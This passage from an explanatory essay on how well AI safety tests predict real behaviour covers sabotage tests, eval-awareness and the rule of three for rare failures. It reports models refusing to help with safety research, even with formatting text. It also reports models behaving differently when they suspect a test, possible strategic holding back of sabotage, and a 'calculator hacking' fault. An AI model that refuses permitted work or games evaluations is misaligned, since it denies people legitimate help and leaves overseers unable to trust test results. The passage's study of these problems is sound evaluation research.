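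Souly and colleagues therefore separate suspicion caused by the surroundings from suspicion caused by the task. Better software can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because few models in ordinary use get a chance to sabotage safety research. Suspicion caused by the task would not matter much if the same task made a model equally suspicious in real use, since the test would still show how the model behaves there.

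They found no sabotage, though they acknowledge that a model might hold back unless it was confident it wouldn't be caught. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research. This also happened twice in the team's own work. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the test scenarios. These two cases show that the refusals were not just a response to the simulation, though they are too few to establish a rate.

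A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a clean result almost uninformative. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of tests that Apollo Research, an outside organisation, ran on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model so often said it was being tested that, in Ivanov's summary, Apollo couldn't properly evaluate its alignment.

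*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

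In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested (like the observer effect in people) made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for (like demand characteristics) changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

If this applies more widely, we can't use the 5 per cent and 99 per cent figures to predict how far a test result will be from real behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still behave normally, or misbehave in a test because it had misunderstood the purpose. Researchers would need to compare its behaviour in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

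### How many conversations a rare failure needs

Even perfectly realistic conversations reveal little about a failure that is too rare to appear among them. For a failure with rate p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with people in crisis in the four-week trial. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

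n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n conversations contain no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Conversations without a failure | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 8,011 (as many as in PRISM) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 100,000 (as in the WildChat simulations) | 1 in 33,000 |
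| 700,000 (as in the GPT-5.4 sample) | 1 in 233,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in a million contains a dangerous reply, a company needs a sample of 3 million conversations with none. If its grader catches only half of the dangerous replies, it needs 6 million with none flagged. ChatGPT receives billions of messages a day, so one dangerous reply per million messages would mean thousands every day.

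The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent, but PRISM's 8,011 conversations came from only 1,500 people. If a failure depends mainly on who is talking, the effective sample size is closer to 1,500, and the true rate could be as high as one person in 500.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than confirming that a known one is rare, because an audit may miss a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They could be confident of getting ten cases of every new kind in 700,000 conversations only if each occurred at least about once in 35,000, which gives 20 expected cases. The audit found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. When the researchers tried it on an earlier release, it did detect calculator hacking, but this was only one success, and the fault was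 fairly common.

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. The company therefore still tests its models on hard cases and has people try to make them fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

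Targeted testing can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about a particular poison, which make up one in a thousand of all conversations. If 30,000 conversations about the poison contain no failures, the failure rate on that subject is probably below 1 in 10,000, and the rate across all conversations below 1 in 10 million. A random sample would need 30 million conversations to support the same conclusion. This works only if the company has guessed the right subject and the 30,000 conversations resemble the ones users have about it. If hired testers write them, they may discuss the poison differently from users, which could make the result too reassuring, as in the first section's example.
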